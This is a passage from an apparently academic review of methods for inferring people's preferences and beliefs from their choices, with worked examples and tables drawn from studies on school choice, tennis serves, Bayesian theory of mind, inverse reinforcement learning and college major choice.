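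Wrong assumptions about people's beliefs can also reverse policy advice. In *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman (2020) studied a system in which a family's best ranking of schools depended on its chances of admission. Their survey showed that families often misjudged these chances, and that families' beliefs predicted their choices. Given these errors, the researchers concluded that families would be better off under a system in which they could simply list schools in their true order of preference. An analyst who assumed that the families' beliefs were accurate would have concluded that the change would make them worse off.

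A disadvantage of measured beliefs compared with rational expectations is that a survey records what people believe now, not what they will believe after a change in policy. Koşar and O'Dea note that researchers must either model how people form beliefs or assume that beliefs will stay the same.

### The people who do not answer

*The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard it is to collect beliefs while people use a website normally. An earlier experiment on MovieLens, a film website, used separate surveys, but the researchers thought people would tire of these over a longer period. From March 2023 to May 2024, they instead asked much the same questions on the home page, in a row of eight films below the recommendations.

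The site made 3,004,020 requests and received 28,457 beliefs, fewer than one for every hundred requests. These came from 3,199 users, and another 19,182 never answered. Among users who answered at least once, the median response rate was about 3 per cent. After four months, the researchers cut the pool of films from about 10,000 to about 1,100 to get more answers about each film.

The answers follow the same patterns as those in the earlier surveys, such as greater certainty about popular films. A film's popularity and how much other users disagreed about it had almost no effect on whether people answered. But the 86 per cent of users who didn't answer may still have held different beliefs from the 14 per cent who did. Suppose 60 per cent of those who answered expected to enjoy a certain film. If we assume nothing about the others, the share of all users who expected to enjoy it could be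 from 9 to 94 per cent.

Aridor and colleagues suggest predicting the missing beliefs from similar users and similar films, as a recommendation system predicts missing ratings. This could work well, but it assumes that people who didn't answer resemble people who did. The data also provide limited evidence of how recommendations change beliefs, because for the average user, only 9.5 per cent of the films they gave beliefs about ever appeared in their recommendations.

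### Treating the goal as known

A professional tennis player serving presumably wants to win the game. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, took this goal as given and inferred what top players believed. The server can aim at the receiver's left, right or body. The relevant beliefs are about how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely the server is to win the point if it does.

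The researchers first estimated these chances from detailed records of what happened after each serve in professional matches. They then estimated the beliefs that would make each player's choice of serves roughly the best available, and found that these beliefs differed from the true chances. If the receiver didn't adapt, serving in the best directions would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 per cent, and Djokovic's against Nadal from 83 to 93.7 per cent.

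Gains this large are possible because a game consists of several points. A server with a 50 per cent chance of winning each point wins half their service games. Raising that chance to 55 per cent raises the share of games won to 62.3 per cent.

Poor planning could also have explained the players' choices, so the researchers compared models in which players plan only for the current serve, to the end of the point or to the end of the game. The whole-game model rarely fitted well, because it required players to be far too pessimistic. Andy Murray won 72 per cent of his service games against Djokovic, but the model could explain his serves only with beliefs that implied he would win 58 per cent. The point-by-point model often fitted better, and planning this way barely lowers a player's chance of winning. With accurate beliefs, Roger Federer would win 87.0 per cent of his service games against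 Djokovic by planning point by point, and 87.7 per cent by planning the whole game. Anderson and colleagues conclude that most of the loss in players' chances of winning comes from mistaken beliefs.

This conclusion depends on the assumed goal. If a player chose some serves to save energy or protect a sore shoulder, this would appear in the model as a mistaken belief. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe a player's health or stamina, but argue that the better strategies would still raise the chance of winning on average. They don't recommend that players adopt these strategies, because opponents would eventually notice the pattern and adjust. Rawat and Rust add that knowing the goal was not enough to identify the beliefs, so the researchers also had to restrict the form the beliefs could take. The model has to fit both the directions and the results of the serves, so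 its estimates are a compromise between what the players seem to have believed and what happened.

Asking the players might not have worked better. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) compared where college players said they were aiming with where their serves landed. The stated targets were riskier than the best ones, but the serves were centred on safer spots, much closer to the best targets. Someone who relied on what the players said would have underestimated how well they chose.

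### Inferring beliefs without a survey or a known goal

Surveys of beliefs are rare, and nobody can now survey the people in historical data. An and colleagues show that choices alone can sometimes identify both beliefs and preferences, if the observer knows the discount factor and the distribution of the noise in people's choices. One version of their method relies on the future mattering less as people approach the end of a series of decisions.

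Suppose Ana is about to leave her site. In her last week, a larger audience next time is no use to her, so she considers only the 200 likes she would lose by posting a joke, and posts one 12 per cent of the time. If she posts jokes more often in the week before, she must expect them to bring a larger audience. Let b be the probability she assigns to a joke doing so. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a large audience worth 600 likes, the joke's advantage, in hundreds of likes, is −2 + 0.5 × b × 6. If she posts jokes 38 per cent of the time in that earlier week, this advantage must be −0.5, so b is 0.5.

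The calculation assumes that the observer knows how much Ana values a large audience, and that neither her tastes nor her beliefs change between the two weeks. An and colleagues don't need to see the final decision if they observe enough earlier ones, but they need beliefs to stay constant, which rules out learning. If someone enjoyed work less as retirement approached, the researchers could mistake this for a belief about the future.

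They applied their method to data on American women's decisions about whether to work. Women in low-income households seemed too optimistic about their household's income rising, and the estimated beliefs of women in high-income households also differed from what happened. With accurate beliefs, women with low or medium household incomes would have been more likely to work, and those with high incomes less likely. Researchers can also estimate goals and beliefs together with Bayesian models, which start by assuming that some combinations of the two are more probable than others.

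### When each approach is defensible

The assumption of rational expectations is easiest to defend when people make the same choice often, soon see the result, and can find out how the alternatives would have turned out. A commuter who has tried both routes to work many times is a good example. Practice may not be enough if people rarely try the alternatives. Tennis players practise a lot and have strong incentives, but a player who seldom serves at the body gets little evidence about how well that serve would work. Before relying on the assumption, an observer should calculate how wrong people's beliefs would have to be for the conclusion to change.

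If a small error in the assumed beliefs would change the inferred preference, and nobody has measured those beliefs, it is better to report a range of possible preferences. A range may be enough to choose a policy, but it is a poor basis for telling Maya whether she would enjoy a degree.

Surveys are most useful for important decisions that people have thought about but seldom make, such as choosing a degree or deciding when to retire. They work best when people have no reason to distort their answers and those who reply resemble those who don't. Researchers should ask before the decision, because people's memories of what they believed may later change to fit what they did. They should also ask early enough that the questions don't influence the decision.

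An observer can reasonably treat people's goal as known when the rules of a game or a large payment give them one dominant aim. But beliefs inferred from that assumption can't be evidence for the goal. If an observer assumes that Ben wants likes, and infers from his photo that he is pessimistic about the joke, his pessimism isn't evidence that he wants likes. The observer could, however, pay Ben for likes on some posts, infer his beliefs from those posts, and use these beliefs to interpret his unpaid posts. This would work as long as the payment didn't lead Ben to think harder about which jokes people like.

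## Inferring goals and beliefs together

An observer who knows neither a person's goal nor their beliefs can infer both at once, using joint Bayesian inference. The observer lists combinations of a goal and a belief, judges in advance how plausible each one is, and checks how well it explains what the person did. The best-known versions of this method date from the 2010s, and researchers were still building on them in 2025 and 2026.

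### A walk past a closed noodle shop

Someone goes out for lunch and ends up at a vegetarian cafe. Instead of the direct route, they took a longer one past a noodle shop, which was closed. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, used a scene much like this to show how false beliefs affect what we can infer about people's tastes. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the method works:

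1. List the possible pairs of goal and belief. The walker prefers either noodles or the cafe, and believes the noodle shop is either open or closed, which makes four pairs.
2. Give each pair a prior probability, meaning its probability before the observer sees the walk. Here all four are equally likely, at 0.25.
3. Work out how probable each pair makes the walk. Someone who wants noodles and thinks the shop is open will very likely go that way, so the probability is 0.9. Nobody else has a reason to take the longer route, so for the other three pairs it is 0.1.
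4. Multiply each prior by the probability of the walk, then divide by the total so that the results add up to one. These are the posterior probabilities.

| Prefers | Believes the shop is | Prior | Probability of the walk | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| noodles | open | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| noodles | closed | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.083 |
| cafe | open | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.083 |
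| cafe | closed | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.083 |

The probability that the walker prefers noodles, which is the sum of the first two posteriors, has risen from 0.5 to 0.83. The probability that they thought the shop was open has also risen to 0.83.

An observer who assumes that the walker knew the shop was closed has only two pairs to compare. The walk has a probability of 0.1 under both, so the observer learns nothing from it about the walker's taste, and the probability that the walker prefers noodles stays at 0.5.

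The 0.9 and 0.1 would normally come from a model of choice. Under the noisy choice rule that described Ana's posts, a 0.9 chance of taking the longer route means that the longer route is worth about 2.2 more to the walker than the direct one, because log(0.9/0.1) is about 2.2. For a series of actions, the observer repeats the multiplication after each one. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes a program that does this for every combination of a goal and a starting state of the world. The program assumes that the person's beliefs are true, so an observer who sees less than the person does can learn about the world from the person's actions.

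### How much depends on the prior

Let q be the prior probability that the walker thinks the shop is open, whichever food they prefer. With noodles and the cafe still equally likely, the probability that the walker prefers noodles after the walk is:

(0.1 + 0.8q) / (0.2 + 0.8q)

| Prior probability that the walker thinks the shop is open | Probability that they prefer noodles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
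| 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.90 |

The walk is strong evidence of a taste for noodles if the shop closed this morning, but weak evidence if it shut down years ago and the walker lives next door. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, 2012) gives a similar example about Harold, a student who walks across campus to the library and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and thought the library was open. If he arrives at midnight on a Saturday, he is more likely to have expected it to be closed but needed a book badly enough to try. If he is carrying a book that is due back tomorrow, he may have come to use the returns box.

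More data does not always make the prior less important. Suppose the walker takes the direct route to the cafe every day, and their beliefs never change. The observer can soon rule out the pair "noodles, open". The other three pairs all predict the direct route equally well, so further observations don't change their relative probabilities. With equal priors, the probability that the walker prefers noodles settles at one third. It settles at about 0.47 for an observer who sets q to 0.1 and about 0.09 for one who sets it to 0.9, however many lunches they observe.

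Joint inference therefore doesn't remove the ties described in earlier sections. When several explanations are observationally equivalent, it divides the probability between them in proportion to their priors. This is reasonable if the priors reflect real knowledge, such as how many local people know that the shop has closed. If the priors are guesses, a single figure like 0.83 looks more certain than it is, and reporting how the answer changes with q is better.

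### False beliefs and temptation

Evans and colleagues wanted to infer the preferences of people who make systematic mistakes. If the same false belief or temptation repeatedly keeps someone from choosing what they want, a method that treats mistakes as random noise will infer that they don't want it.

Their model describes a walker on a small map by how much they value each restaurant, which restaurants they think are open, how noisy their choices are, and how they weigh the present against the future. Some walkers discount hyperbolically, which means they are especially impatient about short delays. For example, they might take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When day 30 arrives, they change their minds and take the $100.

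Walkers like this may or may not foresee changing their minds. A "naive" walker sets off for the vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and gives in. A "sophisticated" walker knows this would happen and takes a longer route that avoids the doughnuts. In the noodle-shop scene the longer route also leads past the noodles, so someone who takes it might have been avoiding the doughnuts, or might have tried to buy noodles and failed.

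Evans and colleagues gave every characteristic a uniform prior, with all values in a set range equally likely, and computed the posterior over all the combinations. If the walker firmly believed that the noodle shop was open, the walk was most probable when they also valued noodles highly. If they didn't believe it was open, how much they valued noodles didn't affect the probability of the walk, as in the rows of the first table where that probability is 0.1.

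The researchers then compared the model with human judgements. In one experiment, 120 people were aware that the walker had accurate beliefs, and they had seen evidence that the walker preferred the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another experiment, participants knew nothing about the walker's beliefs or tastes and wrote their own explanations. Of these participants, 31 explained the route that ended at the doughnut shop and 40 explained the longer route to the cafe. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation this time, and the model's top three explanations for each route matched people's. Temptation ranked lower in the model because it explains the routes only for a narrow range of tastes. For example, a naive walker must like the cafe enough to set off for it, but not enough to walk past the doughnuts.

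In a third experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker really preferred the cafe, and 54 per cent of participants said the walker did. This is weak evidence that the model matches people's judgements. The paper gives the 54 per cent a margin of error of 7 points, so people may have been evenly split, and the share of people who choose an answer is not the same as one observer's confidence in it. Still, the result suggests that many people don't assume that whatever someone chooses most often is what they like best.

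The model can distinguish between explanations of a walker's route because of its priors and because it allows only a few kinds of mistake. If a walker took the longer route because they were lost or wanted some exercise, the model would instead infer a taste for noodles, a weakness for doughnuts, or very noisy choices. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a better standard than human judgement for testing such models, since people and a model may make the same mistake.

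### How people attribute beliefs and desires

Baker, with Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, had already tested whether people infer beliefs and desires together. Participants watched animations of a student looking for lunch on a campus. Three food trucks, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots for them, and a building may hide one of the spots from the student.

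In one animation, the student walks past the Korean truck to look behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants tended to conclude that the student's favourite was the Mexican truck, which never appears. Walking past the Korean truck suggests that the student wanted something better and thought there was a fair chance of finding it. Turning back shows that the student didn't prefer the Lebanese truck, which leaves only the Mexican one.

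The researchers' model makes the same inference by evaluating many combinations of initial beliefs and desires. In the model, the student updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule whenever a parking spot comes into view, and mostly chooses actions with high expected utility, allowing for the effort of walking. For each animation, 16 participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had expected to find behind the building. The table compares the average ratings with the predictions of the full model and two simpler ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell exactly in line with the predictions.

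| Model | Correlation with ratings of desires | Correlation with ratings of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Student starts with uncertain beliefs and updates them | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Student has beliefs but never updates them | 0.61 | 0.39 |

A student who knew where every truck was would have no reason to look behind the building, and one who never updated their beliefs would have no reason to turn back. The simpler models therefore can't explain the walk without assuming a lot of noise or very odd starting beliefs.

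These figures cover the 54 animations that ran to the end. The researchers excluded another 24 that stopped partway because many participants found them confusing. Most of the model's largest errors came from a few animations in which the student took a route that no combination of belief and desire could justify. Participants still had to give an answer about these animations, and the model's assumption of near-rational behaviour was little help in predicting their answers.

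The model matched ratings of desires better than ratings of beliefs. Baker suggests that actions often show a goal directly, as when someone reaches for a glass, but that no movement shows as clearly what the person thinks is in it. Children show a similar pattern. They can infer goals in their first year but cannot reason reliably about false beliefs until about age four.

The observer knows when each parking spot comes into the student's view. What the student sees largely determines their later beliefs, so the observer has to infer only their starting beliefs and tastes. Using what the student could see to narrow down their beliefs is a precise version of Bennett's constraint on what an animal can believe.

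Tauber and Steyvers (2011), in *Using Inverse Planning and Theory of Mind for Social Goal Inference*, isolated this effect by making the goals simpler. They showed 28 students animations of two triangles, a cop who wanted to catch the robber and a robber who wanted to take some loot and avoid the cop. When one triangle looked towards the other with nothing in the way and then moved towards it, participants overwhelmingly said it was the cop. When there was a closed door between them, participants were much less sure, although the triangle moved in the same way. A model that accounted for both gaze direction and doors matched people's answers better than one in which the triangles knew where everything was.

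Both experiments are about how people interpret behaviour, and they can't show that those interpretations are correct. For example, the hungry student was a drawing, so there was no real favourite truck to compare people's answers with.

### Learning what a user thinks the controls do

Someone steering a robot arm may knock over a cup because they misunderstand the controls. An observer who assumes the person understands the controls will conclude that they wanted to knock it over. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) developed a method for avoiding this mistake by learning what the user thinks each control does.

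In the first stage of the method, the user attempts tasks whose rewards the researchers already know, such as moving to a marked target. The researchers look for beliefs about the controls under which the user's actions would be close to optimal. In the second stage, they hold those beliefs fixed and use them to infer what the user wants in new tasks. The choice formula is the same as for Ana's posts, but in the first stage the reward is known and the transition probabilities the user believes in are unknown.

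One task is not enough to infer what a user believes about the controls. If they press "left" when the target is above them, they may think that "left" means up or that it always takes them straight to the target. But if they press "left" for every target above them and "right" for every target below, one set of beliefs has to explain both habits, so it is much more likely that they think "left" means up.

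The earlier example with 10 states and 3 actions gives a rough idea of how many tasks an observer might need. If the discount factor is known, there are 270 unknown transition probabilities. Each task with a known reward provides 20 more numbers about the user's policy but adds no unknowns, because the user's beliefs stay the same. The observer therefore needs at least 14 tasks to have as many numbers as unknowns. In practice, researchers also restrict the possible beliefs. Reddy and colleagues sometimes assumed that users might be confused about which button produces which movement, but not about which movements are possible.

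They first tested the method on simulated users, whose beliefs they could set. On a grid of 49 squares, they scrambled a user's beliefs about what the four direction buttons did. The method learned these beliefs more accurately with more tasks, and when the confusion was the same on every square rather than varying between squares. In a second simulation, the user believed that objects stop as soon as nobody is pushing them, and the method recovered this belief.

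Reddy and colleagues then tried to infer unknown rewards from users with scrambled buttons. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the users understood the controls, failed. It succeeded once they gave it the beliefs from the first stage. A third method, which estimated rewards and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. They report that learning beliefs without known rewards is possible in principle but usually too difficult in practice. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's rewards from their way of pursuing them.

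Finally, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, giving nine tasks with known rewards. The best explanation of how people played was that they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. The researchers used this to help the players. Whenever a player pressed a button, the program worked out where the player seemed to expect the spacecraft to go, and then fired whichever thruster would take it there.

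Each person played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without it, in varying order, so practice should have benefited both conditions equally. With the help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. Their average agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions, on a seven-point scale, was 2.75 without the help and 5.25 with it.

This is good evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful, but weaker evidence that players held them. As in the tennis study, the method counts any other weakness as a false belief. For example, someone who understands the game perfectly but reacts too slowly will play as if they expected it to be slower. The help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might make landing easier whatever the player believes.

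### Learning from examples with known answers

Schwarzer and colleagues developed supervised reward inference, which also learns from tasks with known rewards but doesn't infer anyone's beliefs. They prove that with enough data and a sufficiently flexible neural network, the reward the method predicts approaches the average reward under the correct Bayesian posterior.

The noodle shop example shows why this can work without any mention of beliefs. Suppose the training examples include 1,000 people who prefer noodles, half of whom think the shop is open, and 1,000 who prefer the cafe. About 500 of the first group and 100 of the second walk past the shop. A system that has learned these frequencies will estimate a 500/600 chance that someone who walks past prefers noodles, the same 0.83 as before.

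The beliefs of the people in the training examples therefore act as a hidden prior. If word later spreads and only a tenth of people think the shop is open, the right answer falls to 0.64, but the system will still give 0.83. Its output would not reveal the error, whereas an observer with an explicit prior could at least change that prior.

In the main tests, a simulated robot arm demonstrated up to 1,280 training tasks, 100 times each. In some demonstrations, the arm only reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking the object up. The system inferred rewards from these gestures, and a robot trained on those rewards covered 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for a robot trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrations made no progress towards the goal.

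The system coped better with consistent errors than with random ones because it could learn to reverse a consistent error. This was true even when the arm always reached for the mirror image of the right place. A system trained on examples with known rewards could therefore distinguish Ana from a version of her who hates likes but always pursues the opposite of what she wants, as long as the training data included both kinds of people and they behaved differently.

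The method needs a lot of examples. On the harder of two tasks, with poor demonstrations, the robot covered 78 per cent of the distance when the system had trained on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 known rewards in each. It covered only 2 per cent when the system had trained on 80 tasks with 100 rewards in each. When the examples didn't cover the situations the robot later explored, the inferred reward was sometimes high in the wrong places, and the robot learned to go there.

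Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, modelled beliefs and desires separately. They simulated pedestrians who visit 24 places and may wrongly think some are closed, and trained a network on the pedestrians' routes and their actual beliefs and desires. If a pedestrian usually visits a place but has stopped going recently, the network can treat this as evidence that they think it is closed. When the researchers changed the belief about a place to "closed", the network's predicted chance of a visit there fell, though not in a simple way.

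The model can identify beliefs and desires because its training data includes the true ones, and Doering and colleagues do not claim that behaviour alone would be enough. The simulation also makes the problem easier by keeping each pedestrian's tastes fixed, whereas a real person who stops going to a noodle shop may just be tired of noodles.

Language models can also supply the probabilities that joint inference needs. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), a language model estimates how probable each action is for a given goal and belief, and the program selects the hypothesis that makes the whole series of actions most probable. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes a related system that also chooses which mental states to consider, so nobody has to specify them for each new kind of question. This makes the method much easier to apply to everyday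 scenes, but selecting a single hypothesis hides any ties. If the walker always takes the direct route to the cafe, three of the four pairs of goal and belief explain the route equally well, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

### Beliefs about what others will do

When several people or animals interact, their choices depend partly on what they expect from each other. Recent methods for these cases mostly assume or measure those expectations instead of inferring them. (Researchers have also begun to model the beliefs of people who rate AI systems, as in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025).)

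*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) studied language models playing three games in which each player can gain at the group's expense. It used the models' choices to infer two things together: how much the models valued their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment, and how their decisions fell short of the best available. For example, a model might plan only one step ahead or tend to repeat its last action. Preferences and decision habits inferred from one game helped predict choices in the others, while preferences measured with standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not do so consistently.

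This success across games is some evidence that the method found something stable. But Abels and colleagues had to assume how the other player would behave when they calculated what each action was worth. A language model that contributes to a shared pot because it expects its partner to contribute in return could look generous if the calculation assumes a partner who never reciprocates. They acknowledge that a mistaken view of the other player can produce cooperation.

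In *MA-UITD*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) inferred separate rewards for animals that act together. They assumed that each animal's expectations match how the others behave, which is rational expectations again, applied to other animals instead of the odds. In one application, pairs of mice had to go to the same place to get a reward, and in each pair one mouse tended to lead and the other to follow. Across five pairs, the inferred rewards suggested that leaders cared mostly about where they were, and followers cared more about being close to their partner.

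A follower might stay close to the leader because it likes company or because it expects the leader to know where to go. If the leader doesn't behave as the follower expects, the method could mistake that expectation for a liking for company. Zhang and colleagues leave inferring each animal's beliefs jointly with its rewards to future work.

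## Testing an inferred goal by changing what people know or face

Leo spends 99 days copying figures from paper forms into a spreadsheet. On day 100 he stops and collects a large bonus for finishing. An observer who thinks Leo enjoys dull work expects him to copy figures every day, and is right on 99 of the 100 days. An observer who thinks he wants the bonus, and who understands its terms, is right on all 100. The two observers attribute different goals to Leo, but their predictions differ only on the last day.

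An observer who has inferred the right goal can even predict less accurately than one who has inferred the wrong goal. Suppose the second observer wrongly believes that Leo thinks 95 days of work will earn the bonus. This observer expects him to stop after day 95, so is wrong about days 96 to 99 and scores 96 per cent. Anyone who picks the theory with the better record will then conclude that Leo likes copying figures.

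Asking for probabilities is a fairer test, because it penalises confident mistakes. If the first observer gives copying a probability of 0.99 every day, the probability of Leo's whole record is 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0037. To match this, the second observer must assign a probability of about 0.946 each day to what Leo actually does. An observer who understands the goal but is a little unsure about Leo's days off, and so gives 0.94, still scores lower than the first.

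More data of the same kind does not help much. If the observer sets some days aside to test the theories, both will pass unless day 100 is among them. More data can make the inference worse if the model is misspecified, meaning that its assumptions exclude the process that produced the data. Suppose a student cares about an essay but keeps putting it off, and the observer's model does not allow for procrastination. The model gives a student who cares a 0.6 chance of starting on any given day, and one who doesn't care a 0.1 chance. After five days without a start, an observer who began with even odds will put the probability that the student cares at under 2 per cent.

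Leo's employer could find out which goal he has by offering him the bonus on day 50 with no further work. Leo would go home if he wants the money and carry on if he enjoys copying. This test changes his circumstances, but in other cases it is easier to change what a person believes.

### Telling people the odds

Two explanations fitted Dana's bets on the weather. In the first, she gives rain a probability of 0.5 and values a pound equally whether or not it rains. In the second, she gives rain a probability of 0.8, and a pound is worth 0.625 to her if it rains and 2.5 if it stays dry.

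Evidence such as dark clouds could not distinguish them, but a stated probability can if Dana accepts it, because it replaces both beliefs with the same number. Suppose a forecaster she trusts completely tells her that the chance of rain is 0.5.

| Ticket | Equal weights | Weights of 0.625 and 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| £10 if it rains | 0.5 × 1 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 0.625 × 10 = 3.125 |
| £8 if it stays dry | 0.5 × 1 × 8 = 4 | 0.5 × 2.5 × 8 = 10 |

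Dana will now choose the rain ticket if the first explanation is right and the dry ticket if the second is. With these tickets, any stated probability of rain between about 0.44 and 0.76 would distinguish the two explanations. A forecast of 0.8 would not, because she would choose the rain ticket under either one.

The observer can also measure the weights by keeping the forecast at 0.5 and varying the dry prize until Dana doesn't mind which ticket she gets. If that happens at £10, she values a pound equally in any weather. If it happens at £2.50, a pound is worth four times as much to her on a dry day as on a wet one. The observer can then use her earlier bets to work out what she believed before she heard the forecast.

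The test depends on Dana accepting the forecast. Suppose the second explanation is true and she moves only halfway, from 0.8 to 0.65. She will have no preference between the bets when the dry prize is about £4.64, and an observer who assumes she believes 0.5 will conclude that a pound is worth about 2.2 times as much to her on a dry day, rather than four times. If she ignores the forecast altogether, she will bet exactly as before, and the observer will wrongly conclude that she values money equally in any weather. It therefore helps to ask people what they believe after giving them new information.

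### An experiment on choosing a degree

Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, used information in this way to study how much students care about pay. In 2010 they surveyed New York University undergraduates online, and they analysed the answers of 488. The students estimated what American graduates in several groups of subjects earn at 30. They also said what they expected to earn themselves with a degree in each group, or with no degree, and how likely they were to end up with each. The researchers then showed the students figures on the earnings and employment of American workers and asked again about their own prospects.

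Students gave both sets of answers in a single session of about 90 minutes, so their tastes had little time to change. Comparing each student's second answers with the first removes the effect of anything that stayed the same, such as a love of poetry.

On average, the students overestimated the pay of women with degrees in economics or business by 31 per cent and that of men by 17 per cent, though some students underestimated pay. The table shows how their answers about themselves changed.

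| Degree | Average change in own expected earnings at 30 | Chance of graduating with it, before | Change in that chance, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics or business | −12% | 30.4% | +1.2 |
| Engineering or computer science | −3% | 6.7% | +2.3 |
| Humanities, arts and other social sciences | +3% | 42.6% | −3.9 |
| Natural sciences or maths | −1% | 18.2% | +0.4 |
| None | +33% | 2.4% | +0.1 |

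To estimate how much pay mattered, Wiswall and Zafar first compared different students, using only the answers they gave before receiving the information. A student who expected to earn 10 per cent more in some subject, relative to the humanities, had about 17 per cent higher odds of choosing it over the humanities. They then looked at how each student's answers changed after the information. A 10 per cent rise in a student's relative expected earnings was associated with a rise of only about 1.4 per cent in the odds, which they could not clearly distinguish from zero. The estimate was nearly twice as large for students in their first two years, who could change subject more easily, but still far below 17 per cent.

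The gap probably arises because students expect to earn more in subjects they like. An observer who compares an economist with a poet sees that the economist expects to earn more from economics, and attributes the choice to money when it depends a good deal on taste. Measuring beliefs, as Manski recommended, does not by itself remove this mistake, because the beliefs are correlated with the tastes.

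The researchers also built a model of the students' choices that included expected earnings, ability, working hours, marriage and a spouse's income. They started with a student equally likely to choose engineering or the humanities, which means odds of 1, and added the influences one at a time. Expected earnings raised the odds of choosing engineering by 0.03, and beliefs about ability lowered them by 0.07. Taste lowered them by 0.80, leaving them at 0.17.

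"Taste" here means whatever the other influences don't explain, including enjoyment of the subject, the difficulty of switching late in a degree, and features of jobs that the survey didn't ask about. The experiment is therefore good evidence that comparing students exaggerates the influence of pay, but weaker evidence that students mostly choose what they enjoy.

### How people respond to being told

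After seeing the actual figures, students who had underestimated graduates' earnings by 10 per cent raised their own expected earnings by only about 0.8 per cent on average. They may have accepted the figures but reasonably thought that national averages were a poor guide to their own earnings, because they had much higher test scores than most Americans. An observer therefore cannot assume that people will adopt a figure as their own belief when they are told it. Wiswall and Zafar avoided this problem by using the beliefs students reported afterwards.

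Many students changed their expectations a great deal, but the size of their original errors explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in these changes. A control group who received no information gave nearly the same answers both times, so careless answering is probably not the reason. The students who received the figures must have been reacting to more than having their own mistakes corrected.

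The table is consistent with this. On average, students came to expect less from economics and slightly more from the humanities, yet they moved away from the humanities and towards economics. These are averages, so the students who changed their plans may not be the ones who lowered their expectations. But seeing a page of salaries may also have made pay more prominent in their minds, which would change what they wanted, at least for the moment. Students also raised their estimates of their own ability in engineering by 11 points on a 100-point scale, though the figures they saw were not about ability. The researchers measured ability and could allow for it, but not for changes in beliefs they hadn't asked about, such as how pleasant an engineer's working day is.

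People may also change their answers because they think a researcher wants them to. Wiswall and Zafar consider this unlikely in an anonymous online survey. In a 2012 follow-up, the expectations and choices of 115 of the students were closer to their answers after seeing the figures than to their answers before. This suggests the information had a lasting effect, but it can't show whether the information changed their beliefs or their priorities.

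### Watching one person in two environments

Changing a person's circumstances can also help distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. For example, Ana's weekly posts fitted equally well with her wanting likes, wanting a large audience, or enjoying jokes.

Cao and colleagues proved when a second environment is enough to remove this ambiguity. Their theorem concerns two Markov decision processes with the same states, actions and rewards, but different transition probabilities or discount factors. The observer knows all of these except the rewards, and knows the person's policy in both. In either environment alone, a rival reward function fits if it differs from the true one by a shaping term, which is built from an arbitrary number h(s) for each state. To fit both policies, the rival's difference from the truth must be a shaping term in both environments at once:

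β₁ Σₛ′ p₁(s′|s, a) h₁(s′) − h₁(s) = β₂ Σₛ′ p₂(s′|s, a) h₂(s′) − h₂(s), for every state s and action a

The environments differ enough if this can hold only when h₁ or h₂ is the same number in every state. The rival reward function then differs from the true one only by a constant added to every reward, which never affects a choice.

Suppose Ana's site changes, so that a joke brings a large audience with probability q and a photo still brings a small one. Let h be the shaping number for the large audience, which was 0 if she wants likes, 4 if she wants an audience and 6 if she enjoys jokes. With her discount factor of 0.5, the advantage of a joke over a photo is:

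(−2 + 0.5h) + 0.5 × q × (6 − h) = −2 + 3q + 0.5h(1 − q)

The first bracket is the immediate difference in reward, and the rest is the value of a better audience next week. On the old site q was 1, so h dropped out of the formula and the advantage was 1 under every explanation. For any other q, h stays in and affects what Ana does.

| Chance that a joke brings a large audience | Jokes if she wants likes | Jokes if she wants an audience | Jokes if she enjoys jokes |
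|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (old site) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 95% | 70% | 72% | 73% |
| 50% | 38% | 62% | 73% |
| 0% | 12% | 50% | 73% |

Any change in q identifies h in principle, but a small change is nearly useless in practice. With q at 95 per cent, the observer would need roughly 900 posts to tell 70 per cent from 73 per cent with reasonable confidence, which is about 17 years at one post a week. With q at 0 per cent, a few months of posts would be enough. Cao and colleagues make the general point that if two environments differ barely enough to identify the rewards, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the inferred rewards.

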